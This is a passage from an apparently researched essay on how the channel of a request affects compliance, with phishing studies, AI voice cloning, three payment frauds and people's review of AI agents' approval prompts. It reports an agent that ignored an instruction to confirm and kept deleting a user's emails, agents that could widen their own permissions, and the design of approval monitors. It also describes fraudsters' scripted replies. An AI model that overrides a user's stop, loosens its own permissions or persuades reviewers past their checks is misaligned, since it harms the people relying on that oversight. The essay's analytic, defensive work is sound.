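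People trusted the requesters more in person, felt more empathy for them and found it more uncomfortable to refuse. Roghanizad and Bohns attribute the students' wrong guesses to trust and empathy, because the students had foreseen the discomfort but not the distrust of emails. Discomfort could still be a reason people said yes, even if it doesn't explain the wrong guesses. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because people gave them after answering the request, and those who had agreed may have wanted to justify their decision.

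### Friends, phone calls and live chat

The same researchers later compared more channels. According to a Cornell University release, *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), 490 people in the experiments asked 1,490 respondents for help proofreading half a page. Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, describes the two main experiments. In one, each participant asked five friends in person, by video call, by audio call, or in a recorded video or audio message. Asking in person worked significantly better than any other channel. In the other, audio and video calls both worked significantly better than email.

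Participants again underestimated these differences. They did not expect asking in person to work better than asking by video, and they expected it to have a smaller advantage over audio than it did. They also underestimated the advantage of calls over email.

The National Association of Realtors, a trade body for American estate agents, reports that audio and video requests were 86% more effective than email, and requests in person were 67% more effective than audio and video requests. Multiplied together, these figures would make asking a friend in person about three times as effective as emailing, but they seem to come from different experiments. They are also relative, so an 86% increase could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 93%. The association also repeats the figure of 34 times, which comes from the earlier experiment with strangers.

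According to the Cornell release, video had no clear advantage over audio. Audio and video groups also cooperated about equally in Bos and colleagues' social dilemma games. If approvals work the same way, a fraudulent video call may put little more pressure on the manager than a phone call, even if the face makes the caller more believable.

*People are more likely to promise to help you* (LSE Business Review, 2016) describes an experiment by Julian Conrads and Tommaso Reggiani that separated the effect of a live exchange from the effect of hearing a voice. A research assistant asked students to promise to complete a short online survey within 24 hours, using the same script in every channel. Face to face, 88% promised, compared with 85% by phone, 78% in a live text chat, 67% by email in the laboratory and 53% by email at home.

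Although the chat was also text, its success rate was closer to that of the phone than to that of either email condition. This suggests that having to answer at once matters more than hearing a voice. Ignored emails are a less likely explanation for the difference, because the students emailed in the laboratory were on site and presumably saw the request. A chat message could therefore put some of the same pressure on a reviewer as a phone call.

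Students kept between 36% and 51% of their promises, with no significant difference between channels. A student who regretted saying yes could skip the survey, but when a manager approves a payment, the money may go out immediately.

### Why refusing is hard

There is some evidence for the awkwardness that social presence theory suggests. Roghanizad and Bohns cite earlier research in which people felt uncomfortable saying no, partly because a refusal can imply something unpleasant about the requester and partly because they disliked letting someone down. In the Cornell release, Bohns says people agree even to things they would rather not do "because they feel bad saying 'no' in the moment".

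The person asking often doesn't notice this pressure to agree. In at least 12 studies before *Ask in Person*, participants approached more than 14,000 strangers in total and consistently underestimated how many would say yes. A real director who phones about an urgent invoice may not realise how hard it is for the manager to insist on verifying the request.

Robert and Dennis point out that a live caller also expects a prompt answer. Conrads and Reggiani suggest that people answer live requests more automatically, while a delay gives them time to think about the effort involved and perhaps refuse.

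Callers can also answer objections immediately. If the manager says that the firm confirms new bank details in writing, the caller can offer a reason to make an exception, whereas the writer of an email would have had to anticipate the objection. This is one reason security specialists distinguish phishing, in which an attacker sends a message and waits, from pretexting, in which the attacker invents a situation and often manipulates the victim in real time. Ucar (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, quotes the telecoms company Verizon's warning that it is not simple to train help-desk staff to stop being helpful when a caller is manipulating them.

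Finally, a voice can convey authority. The manager may be more aware of a senior colleague's rank when hearing their impatient tone than when reading their name at the bottom of an email. The evidence for this effect is weaker, and a small experiment with a fake message from a chief financial officer, described below, suggests the opposite.

### Approving a request despite doubts

Social pressure can cause bad approvals, in addition to leniency and poor sensitivity. A reviewer under social pressure may approve a request despite seeing the problem, even though they would refuse it if the decision were private.

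Approval records can hide this. Suppose the reader in the invented example near the start, who refuses 80% of bad requests and 20% of good ones, now receives the same requests by phone. The reader judges them just as well but gives in half the time when they would have refused in writing. The catch rate falls to 40% and the false-stop rate to 10%, so d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.03 and c rises from 0 to 0.77. The reader appears to have become both more lenient and worse at telling bad requests from good ones, although their private judgement has not changed.

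Researchers could identify the problem by asking for a private opinion as well as a decision. This reviewer would also need a different remedy, an easier way to say no. Showing them the two account numbers side by side would help little, because they already suspect that something is wrong.

The experiments with favours show that the channel can change people's answers to a harmless request (proofreading half a page). Because there was nothing wrong with the request, they provide only indirect evidence for this route. Research on social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money, information or access, tests whether people give in to dishonest requests.

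### Phone phishing compared with email phishing

In phone phishing, a caller talks someone into giving access, information or money. Companies and researchers run harmless simulations to measure how often this works. In an early simulation, described in *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011), callers used friendly conversation to try to get 50 bank employees to reveal their personal online banking details. Sixteen gave their user name and password, eight gave only the user name, and 26 refused.

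The share who gave away their full details, 32%, seems alarmingly high for a bank, but the test included no matching email for comparison. Success rates for email also vary widely with the message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of 101 participants, 12% clicked on a link in control emails, compared with 54% for targeted emails written by AI and 54% for emails written by human experts. The 54% is higher than the bank's 32%, but clicking on a link is a much smaller concession than telling someone a password.

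In the largest recent comparison, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median "click" rate was 40% higher in simulations using voice or text messages than in those using email. The difference was small in absolute terms, with medians of 2% and 1.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

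The voice and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns, and Verizon's analysts acknowledged they had struggled to find companies that ran such campaigns. The figure also combines calls with text messages, so it does not show how calls alone performed. Ucar, whose company Keepnet supplied some of the data and sells such simulations, concludes that the median employee is roughly 40% more likely to fall for a phone attempt, all else equal. But all else may not have been equal, because the campaigns could have differed in the pretext, the company and the action that counted as a failure.

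A much smaller experiment did match the pretexts and found the opposite. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) asked 12 people in Munich whether they would respond to five fake messages, each shown in several formats. One message, seemingly from PayPal, warned of unusual account activity, and another offered early access to an Amazon sale.

| Format | Would respond |
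|---|---|
| Email addressed to the participant by name | 53.3% |
| Ordinary email | 48.3% |
| Pop-up window | 15% |
| Voice message | 6.6% |

Twelve people each judged five messages, so the figure for voice represents four positive answers out of 60. Participants often distrusted the voice messages or thought them an inappropriate way to make the request, and one wrote, "This should be sent as an email." In the message closest to a business approval, a fake chief financial officer urgently asked the recipient to open an attached financial report. Four of the 12 would have responded to the personalised email and one to the voice message, so the officer's authority was evidently not enough to make the voice message convincing.

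That comparison was somewhat unfair to the phone, because a voice message cannot carry an attachment and companies such as Netflix seldom phone customers about updated account details. All the recordings used the same synthetic voice, and participants could not talk to it, so they faced no awkward silence and heard no answers to their objections. The experiment therefore shows that an unexpected channel can itself make people suspicious, but it omits most of the reasons a live call might be hard to refuse.

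### Calls voiced by AI

Software can now hold a live phone conversation. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested an AI caller on 240 people who played employees of a fictitious company (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024; published in 2025 as *Sounds Vishy*). The participants had access to both sensitive and harmless information, and the researchers divided them into four groups that received increasingly explicit warnings about phone phishing.

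Overall, 52% disclosed sensitive information. The share was 77% among those who received no warning and 33% among those who received the strongest one. Warnings seem to have helped considerably, but disclosure rates alone cannot show whether they made people better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones or less willing to comply with requests in general.

The results also suggest that some participants may have complied despite doubts. Only 46% rated the caller as mostly or highly credible and trustworthy, but 52% disclosed sensitive information, so at least a dozen people must have disclosed it without rating the caller that highly. Some of them may have been suspicious and given in anyway. Others may have had no strong opinion, or may have assumed they were expected to play along in an experiment with a fictitious company. The secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing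 by revealing them.

Figueiredo and colleagues did not compare the calls with emails or with calls from humans. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* summarises another study, in which some AI voices matched or beat human callers in many of the experiments. Up to 36% of participants "would or might" fall for the scam, a figure that includes people who were undecided. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, regardless of whether participants thought it was a human or an AI.

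If that holds outside the experiment, recognising a synthetic voice may not be enough to protect people. This matters for speaking agents because their operators already know they are talking to a machine. People might find a machine easier to refuse, since it has no feelings to hurt, but none of these phishing studies tested that with an approval request.

### A text chat that raised money

Conversational AI can also persuade people to donate real money by text alone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a professional fundraising firm, with both using text chat. After a chat that typically lasted ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

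Among the 2,888 people in the experiment, those who chatted with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who chatted with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers' firm knew the cause well, having raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. But the canvassers had to type and could not be seen or heard, so the experiment does not show that AI would raise more than they would by phone or in person.

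The AI's advantage may have come from how much it could write. In related studies on political opinions, AI models replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

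An operator who questions an AI agent's plan in a chat could face a similar volume of plausible reasons. Speech might weaken the advantage of giving many reasons, because 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud. A richer channel could therefore be less effective than a lean one for an AI that persuades by supplying many claims.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found a similar advantage for AI over a human in a simulated romance scam. Compliance was 46% with the AI and 18% with the human operator, according to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026). The study had only 22 participants, so about ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. After the conversations ended, participants learned that one of their partners was an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

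The donations show that people can be more willing to hand over money after a purely written conversation. But giving a few pence to charity is not a mistake, and people might resist harder if a chat partner asked for €48,000. The effect also did not seem to last. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no influence on donations. Even a temporary effect could be enough for fraud, though, because a fraudulent payment needs only one approval.

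## Three payment frauds: Fideuram, Arup and a stopped wire in New York

Unlike most simulated phishing calls, these three frauds put real money at stake. In February 2026, criminals persuaded the Italian private bank Fideuram to transfer €95 million. Two years earlier, the engineering firm Arup had lost $25 million after a deepfake video call. US prosecutors allege that in October 2024 fraudsters deceived an employee of a New York investment bank into authorising a wire transfer of about $2.85 million, which the bank's back office stopped. The criminals also relied heavily on writing, although news coverage of such cases tends to focus on the imitated voice or face.

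### Fideuram, 23–25 February 2026

Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. The most detailed account of the fraud is Williams's *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (2026), which summarises a seizure decree from the Court of Milan. This account is second-hand, but La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same dates and the same missing sum.

On Monday 23 February, Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender wanted help with the urgent purchase of a foreign bank. The deal supposedly had to stay secret and go through Fideuram to prevent a leak. Molesini noticed that the message did not come from the number he had for Messina, but its familiar tone and references convinced him.

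The request could seem plausible. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the sum was normal for this kind of deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion. The sender also hinted that technical problems kept Intesa from making the payments itself.

Someone posing as a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman then contacted Molesini without the real partner's knowledge. Two unnamed sources quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) said the fraudsters used AI to copy the lawyer's voice on a phone call. Molesini knew the lawyer and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

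The supposed lawyer asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers appeared to have signed. He also sent eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper, so the bank received the account details in writing.

Meanwhile, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury also received a WhatsApp message. Someone posing as the company's chief executive told him that Molesini would contact him about urgent, confidential transfers. When Molesini did, the message seemed genuine.

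Fideuram made the first transfer that same Monday, sending €4.98 million to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI in Portugal. On Tuesday, it made six more transfers to other Portuguese companies. On Wednesday, it sent four payments totalling €42.565 million to a company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. The eleven transfers added up to €95.18 million, so Tuesday's six must have come to about €47.6 million.

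Also on Wednesday, Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's internal checks then exposed the fraud. Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram with detecting the problem and do not mention this warning. Both versions can be true, but if Banco BPI noticed first, the first doubt that led to action came from a bank the criminals had apparently not tried to persuade.

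Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to Reuters.

### How much money came back

The published figures for the recovered money do not agree:

| Account | Recovered or blocked | Still missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, from the court decree | €55.7 million | €39.5 million | €95.2 million |
| Reuters, from its sources | about €53 million | about €36 million | about €89 million |
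| il Giornale, 26 September | €59 million | €36 million | €95 million |

Only Williams's figures include a breakdown. All of the €42.565 million sent to Hong Kong came back, and the authorities blocked €13.1 million at Banco BPI. The rest passed through foreign accounts and payment companies to cryptocurrency platforms.

Reuters' figures leave about €6 million of the stolen €95 million unexplained. Rounding may account for part of this. On 25 September, il Giornale reported that "more than" €40 million had come back from China and that prosecutors had secured €13 million in Portugal. Those figures add up to Reuters' €53 million if one ignores "more than". The €59 million in il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), published a day later, equals €95 million minus €36 million.

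It is less clear why one report puts the missing sum at €39.5 million and the others at €36 million. A Milan judge signed the decree in May, so investigators may have found another €3.5 million by September, but none of the reports mentions this. They also disagree about where the money went. Reuters' sources named mainly China and Hong Kong, but according to Williams, about 55% went to Portuguese companies.

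### Arup and the video call

The Arup fraud took place in early 2024, when a deepfake on a business video call was still a novelty. Arup is a British engineering firm with an office in Hong Kong, though Il Post describes the victim as a financial institution. An employee in that office received a message about a confidential transaction and became suspicious. The employee then received an invitation to a video conference, in which a deepfake of the firm's finance chief confirmed the request and authorised the payment.

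Of the three cases, Arup best supports the claim that a richer channel lowers scrutiny, because the same person doubted a written request and then accepted it after a video call. Similarly, Groh and colleagues found that pairing false voices with genuine footage of a president made people more willing to believe every voice.

Still, the call did more than add cues. It was a second contact, apparently from a senior manager, and it gave the employee a reason to think that someone had already approved the payment. A second email from the finance chief might also have removed some of the doubt. The story presumably depends on the employee's memory too, and a person who has just sent $25 million to criminals has good reason to stress how convincing the call was.

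### The indictment in New York

On 5 November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges of wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering against three people. By then, prosecutors could describe fake calls from executives as a routine. The losses exceeded $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Police arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom, where they are awaiting extradition. No court has ruled on the allegations that follow.

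The alleged routine had three steps. An employee, often in accounting, would receive an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The group would then arrange a phone or video call and use AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. Finally, the false chief executive would refer the employee to a group member posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who would tell the employee where to send the money.

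Brinsa (2026) explains in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the lawyers' names were generally real. An employee who looked one up would probably find an actual lawyer at one of the world's 50 largest firms, but the search wouldn't show whether that lawyer was the person on the phone.

One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to the script, the company being bought was publicly listed, which made secrecy especially important. If the employee asked whether any colleagues had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the false lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected this question and that nobody else had signed yet. This would have given the employee an apparent legal reason not to consult anyone, and the employee might have felt that doing so would go against the chief executive.

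With the script, the impostor could answer this objection as soon as the employee raised it. The reply would probably have worked in a live text chat too, so the advantage comes more from fast feedback than from the sound of a voice.

The attempted fraud against the New York investment bank began on 8 October 2024, when an employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive. It arrived through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement attached and instructions to call a named outside lawyer to set up a "compliance call" later that day. The employee authorised the wire, but the back office, which processes payments after other staff approve them, stopped it.

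Brinsa points out that the indictment gives no reason why the back office stopped the wire. The staff may have recognised a fraud, applied a routine limit, found a mismatch in the account details or received a warning from another bank. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island allegedly lost $2,684,580 to the same method. Without knowing how each bank processed payments, we cannot tell whether the New York bank had a better procedure or was just lucky.

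Even so, Banco BPI's staff and the New York back office both dealt with the payments, and there is no sign that either had spoken to the impostors. It may be easier to judge a transfer without having heard the story behind it. Two cases are too few to establish this, particularly when the reason is unknown in one of them.

### Who supplied the confirmation

In each case, the person who paid or approved had received what looked like confirmation:

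| Person deceived | Channel of the request | Channel of the confirmation | Who supplied the contact details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram's chairman | WhatsApp text | Phone call in a lawyer's voice, then documents | The criminals, who made contact each time |
| Fideuram's finance head | Not reported (the real chairman made the request) | Earlier WhatsApp text | The criminals, who sent the text |
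| Arup employee | Written message | Video call | The criminals, who sent the invitation |
| New York bank employee (alleged) | Email | Planned call with a supposed lawyer | The criminals, who named the lawyer in the email |

The confirmation came by voice in some cases and by video or text in others. As the last column shows, none of the reports describes the person deceived confirming the request through contact details obtained independently of the criminals.

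A little probability theory shows why this matters so much. A confirmation is evidence only if it is more likely to follow a genuine request than a fraudulent one. After a confirmation, the odds that a request is genuine are:

odds before × (chance of confirmation if genuine ÷ chance of confirmation if fraudulent)

Suppose the finance manager thinks the request to pay €48,000 is equally likely to be fraudulent or genuine. The manager phones the purchasing director on the number in the firm's directory. The real director would confirm, say, 98% of genuine requests, and might confirm 2% of fraudulent ones by misunderstanding the question. If the director confirms, the odds that the request is genuine rise from 1 to 1 to 49 to 1, so the chance of fraud falls from 50% to 2%.

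If the manager instead calls a number from the email and the request is fraudulent, the person who answers is an accomplice, who will confirm it about 98% of the time, the same rate as for a genuine request. The call therefore leaves the odds at 1, a 50% chance of fraud, however lifelike the voice is.

Further confirmations of this kind add nothing. If the manager mistook three accomplices for independent witnesses and multiplied the odds that the request was genuine by 49 for each one, the estimated chance of fraud would fall below one in 100,000, while the true chance would still be 50%. Molesini was in a similar position, with a message, a phone call and a set of documents that seemed to come from different sources but all came from the same criminals.

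The lawyer's role made this mistake easier. Molesini recognised the voice, which gave him some reason to think he was speaking to the lawyer. But even a genuine lawyer would only have known what the client had told him, so somebody still had to ask Messina whether he wanted the money. Recognising the voice apparently also helped persuade Molesini that Messina had made the request and that the bank should pay.

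The finance head's case is harder because the request he received did come from Molesini. If he had phoned Molesini on a known number, he would have recognised the voice correctly and heard a sincere confirmation. An independent check of the requester's identity can therefore fail to expose a fraud when the requester is also a victim. The finance head would have had to check with the chief executive, in whose name the criminals had written.

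The message to the finance head was also effective because it predicted that the chairman would ask for confidential transfers. When the chairman did so, the sender seemed to have inside knowledge. A real chief executive would have known about the request in advance, but the criminals knew too, because they had prompted Molesini to make it.

### Whether the voice was decisive

The evidence that a voice persuaded the victim is strongest at Arup, where the employee had doubts before the call and paid after it. At Fideuram, Molesini had also noticed the unfamiliar number before he heard a voice he recognised. He might have become suspicious again if he hadn't recognised the lawyer's voice. In both cases, the victim noticed something wrong with a written message and was then reassured through a richer channel.

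But Williams attributes Molesini's acceptance of the number to the message's tone and references, with the documents as further support. Williams considers the text message to the finance head the decisive confirmation. Reuters and the Italian newspapers give the voice a larger role. Nobody can rerun the fraud without the phone call, so these are judgements about what mattered most rather than findings.

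It is also somewhat uncertain whether AI produced the voice. Williams's summary mentions an impostor who contacted Molesini but doesn't describe his voice. The claim that it was AI-generated comes from Reuters' sources and from the newspaper Corriere della Sera, whose reporting Il Post and il Giornale follow. None of their articles explains how investigators established this. A skilled human mimic is less likely but would also fit what Molesini heard.

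The finance head's case is the clearest evidence that a voice is not always needed. According to Williams's account, the finance head made the transfers although his only direct contact with the criminals was a text message. The fraud as a whole may still have depended on the voice, because if Molesini would have refused without the phone call, the finance head would never have received Molesini's request. The finance head was also acting on both the message and an instruction from the real chairman, which would have carried considerable authority by itself.

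Older frauds suggest that voice cloning played a smaller role. Williams mentions a member of a group that posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire money for secret takeovers. A US court sentenced him to 43 months in prison in 2018. The group's story was almost the same as the one used at Fideuram, and it worked before convincing voice clones were widely available. The group took just over a million dollars, far less than the criminals in Milan, but the difference could reflect the choice of victim, since few targets can send €95 million in three days.

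A cloned voice is not always enough either. In early 2025, fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked wealthy business figures for money to free hostages. The oil businessman Massimo Moratti paid nearly €1 million in two transfers, which prosecutors later traced to a Dutch account and blocked. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) names two other prominent targets, but Moratti appeared to be the only confirmed victim who had paid (LaPresse, 2025). The others may have doubted the voice, the story or the bank details, or been slower to act.

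The criminals who targeted Fideuram used each channel for a different purpose. They made the request by text, used a familiar voice for reassurance and sent the account details in documents. This resembles the advice in media synchronicity theory that colleagues use conversation to reach a shared understanding and writing to convey details. Staff could check the written details, but reading them carefully without comparing them with a source outside the criminals' control would not have exposed the fraud.

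### Which frauds become public

The frauds that reach the news are a poor guide to how well voice clones work. When a manager hangs up on a fake director, the firm may not tell anyone, and reporters have little reason to cover it. If voice clones failed 99 times out of 100, the public might still hear mainly about the one that succeeded.

Banks can also keep successful frauds quiet. The Fideuram transfers took place in February, but the story appeared only in late September, and even then Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds with cloned voices, of about €24 million and €2 million. Both investigations followed complaints from the banks, il Giornale reports. A bank that refused to pay would have had less reason to complain. The stopped wire in New York is an exception, though Brinsa notes that the indictment mentions the back office in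 only half a sentence.

The same indictment gives a rough indication of how often such attempts fail. The defendants targeted thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The six victims whose losses it lists lost about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies would account for the $129 million. Out of 2,000 targets, that would be a success rate of roughly 1%. The true rate could be several times higher if the listed losses are unusually large, but most of the attempts must have failed unless the typical loss was very small.

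Calls can also seem more persuasive than they are when the people who ignored the first email never receive one. Suppose criminals email 2,000 employees, 60 reply and take a call, and 24 of those pay. The response rate is 3% for the email and 40% for the call. But the 60 had already taken the email seriously, and the other 1,940 might have been just as sceptical on the phone, so these rates don't show that the phone is 13 times as effective. The calls may have persuaded many people to pay, or they may mostly have gone to people who were already inclined to.

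Press coverage probably adds to the distortion, because a cloned voice makes a better story than a forged power of attorney. On 25 September, il Giornale described the voice at Fideuram as a leap in quality over earlier frauds, including the one against Moratti, although that fraud had also used a falsified voice. The earlier cases it lists include losses of €5.5 million at the gambling company Sisal and €18 million at the engineering group Maire Tecnimont.

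Some uses of cloned voices may also go unrecognized. A phone call often leaves no recording, so a victim may never learn that software produced the voice, and investigators may file the case as ordinary email fraud. The known cases may therefore undercount these frauds, even if they make the success rate look too high.

The criminals' own files may contain better evidence. A list of everyone a group contacted, with the channels it used and who paid, would show how often each approach failed. Criminals choose whom to call, so this would not be a fair experiment, but it would reveal more about the effects of voice and video than another account of a single large loss. Prosecutors who can describe thousands of targets may already have part of such a list.

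## How people review written approval requests from AI agents

The bank staff in these frauds seldom saw a request like the one that deceived them, while a person who supervises an AI agent may see dozens of approval requests in an afternoon, nearly all in writing and most of them harmless. A spoken request can only weaken scrutiny that a written one would have received, so the effect of speech depends on how closely people read written requests. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, because agents are far more common in their work than elsewhere.

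### How an agent asks

An agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that carries out what the model proposes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The user types a task, and the harness passes it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as deleting a particular file. The harness checks the call against its rules, which may allow the action, block it or require approval. If the rules require approval, the harness shows the proposed action to the operator and waits. If the operator approves, the harness carries out the action and sends the result to the model, which proposes the next step. If the operator refuses, the model may look for another way to do the task. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

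An agent's pause for approval is dependable only if the harness enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Products differ in which actions require approval. On the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. Otherwise, an agent could loosen its own permissions by editing its settings. Of the six coding agents Zhong and colleagues compared, three could change any project file without asking, and the other three asked first.

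A one-off approval covers a single action, while a session-wide approval also covers later actions of the same type until the session ends. The coding agent Codex offers both, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Some products also let the operator save a permanent rule. If a finance manager gives an invoice agent session-wide approval to make payments, the first payment may be correct, but the second will go out without the manager seeing it, even if its account number is wrong.

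With automatic approval, no person sees the request. An operator can switch off all approval prompts, which many developers call "YOLO mode", or let software decide. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode that leaves Codex's limits unchanged but has a second agent judge its requests to go beyond them.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a similar "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an AI classifier checks the riskier actions, first with a quick filter that errs towards blocking and then with a slower review of anything the filter flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Human operators usually do see those explanations and can be swayed by them. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual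 and team plans in August 2026.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had reported 93% earlier that year. Both figures leave out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

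Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. There are at least three possible explanations for the rate. One is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many routine requests. Another is that people read the prompts but cannot tell from them what will happen. A third is reasonable trust, in which operators save their attention for the few requests that could do real damage because the agent seldom proposes anything bad.

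An invented example shows why the approval rate cannot distinguish them. Three operators each receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are bad:

| Operator | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired, and refuses at random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% | 0 |
| Attentive, but the prompts hide the consequences | 10 of 100 | 290 of 9,900 | 97% | 0.6 |
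| Trusts the agent with routine work and checks the rest | 80 of 100 | 220 of 9,900 | 97% | 2.9 |

All three reviewers approve 97% of requests, but the first approves 97 bad ones and the third only 20. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, because 99% of the requests are good.

An automated reviewer can approve nearly every request and still be checking them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives an illustrative breakdown of a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. The agent's normal limits allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those 720, or 99%, and refused seven. In a separate test, the same system refused 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted, though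 these may have been easier to recognise than real ones.

### Whether attention declines

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring".

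People probably overstate their own care, so these figures may be too favourable. The interviews also suggest that time pressure, as well as repetition, can make people careless. One developer, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Someone under that pressure could approve the first request of the day as carelessly as the hundredth.

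For an Anthropic coding study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, though the software developer Simon Willison points out that it still let 11% through.

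Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, people who click fastest may also reach their fiftieth prompt soonest, so the 5% figure could partly reflect which testers were still receiving prompts.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity (d′). Suppose they refused 3% of ordinary prompts early in a session, about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Since they caught 17% of the dangerous prompts at that stage, their d′ would be 0.93. Later, they caught only 5% of the dangerous prompts. If they still refused 3% of ordinary ones, their d′ had fallen to 0.24 and they could barely tell the two apart. But if they refused only 0.5% of ordinary prompts by then, their d′ had not changed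 and they had just become more lenient.

The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own, and Anthropic was using the results to promote auto mode. The catch rate on people's own projects may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to suggest careful review.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) written by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects declined over the same months, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise.

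Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because they think a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. The comment counts are weak evidence of habituation. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to improve, so better code would attract fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved. A related study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found a behavioural sign of habituation but no accompanying decline in the language of the reviews.

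### Reading a request without seeing its consequences

Even an alert operator can approve a bad request if the prompt does not show what the request will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Others show only a question about whether to allow "this action".

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it executes whatever code the file contains, so rereading the command does not show what that code will do. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asked permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command, which would have allowed later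 edits to other files without approval.

To find out how often such problems lead to harm, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive or a deleted home directory, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness. The researchers labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

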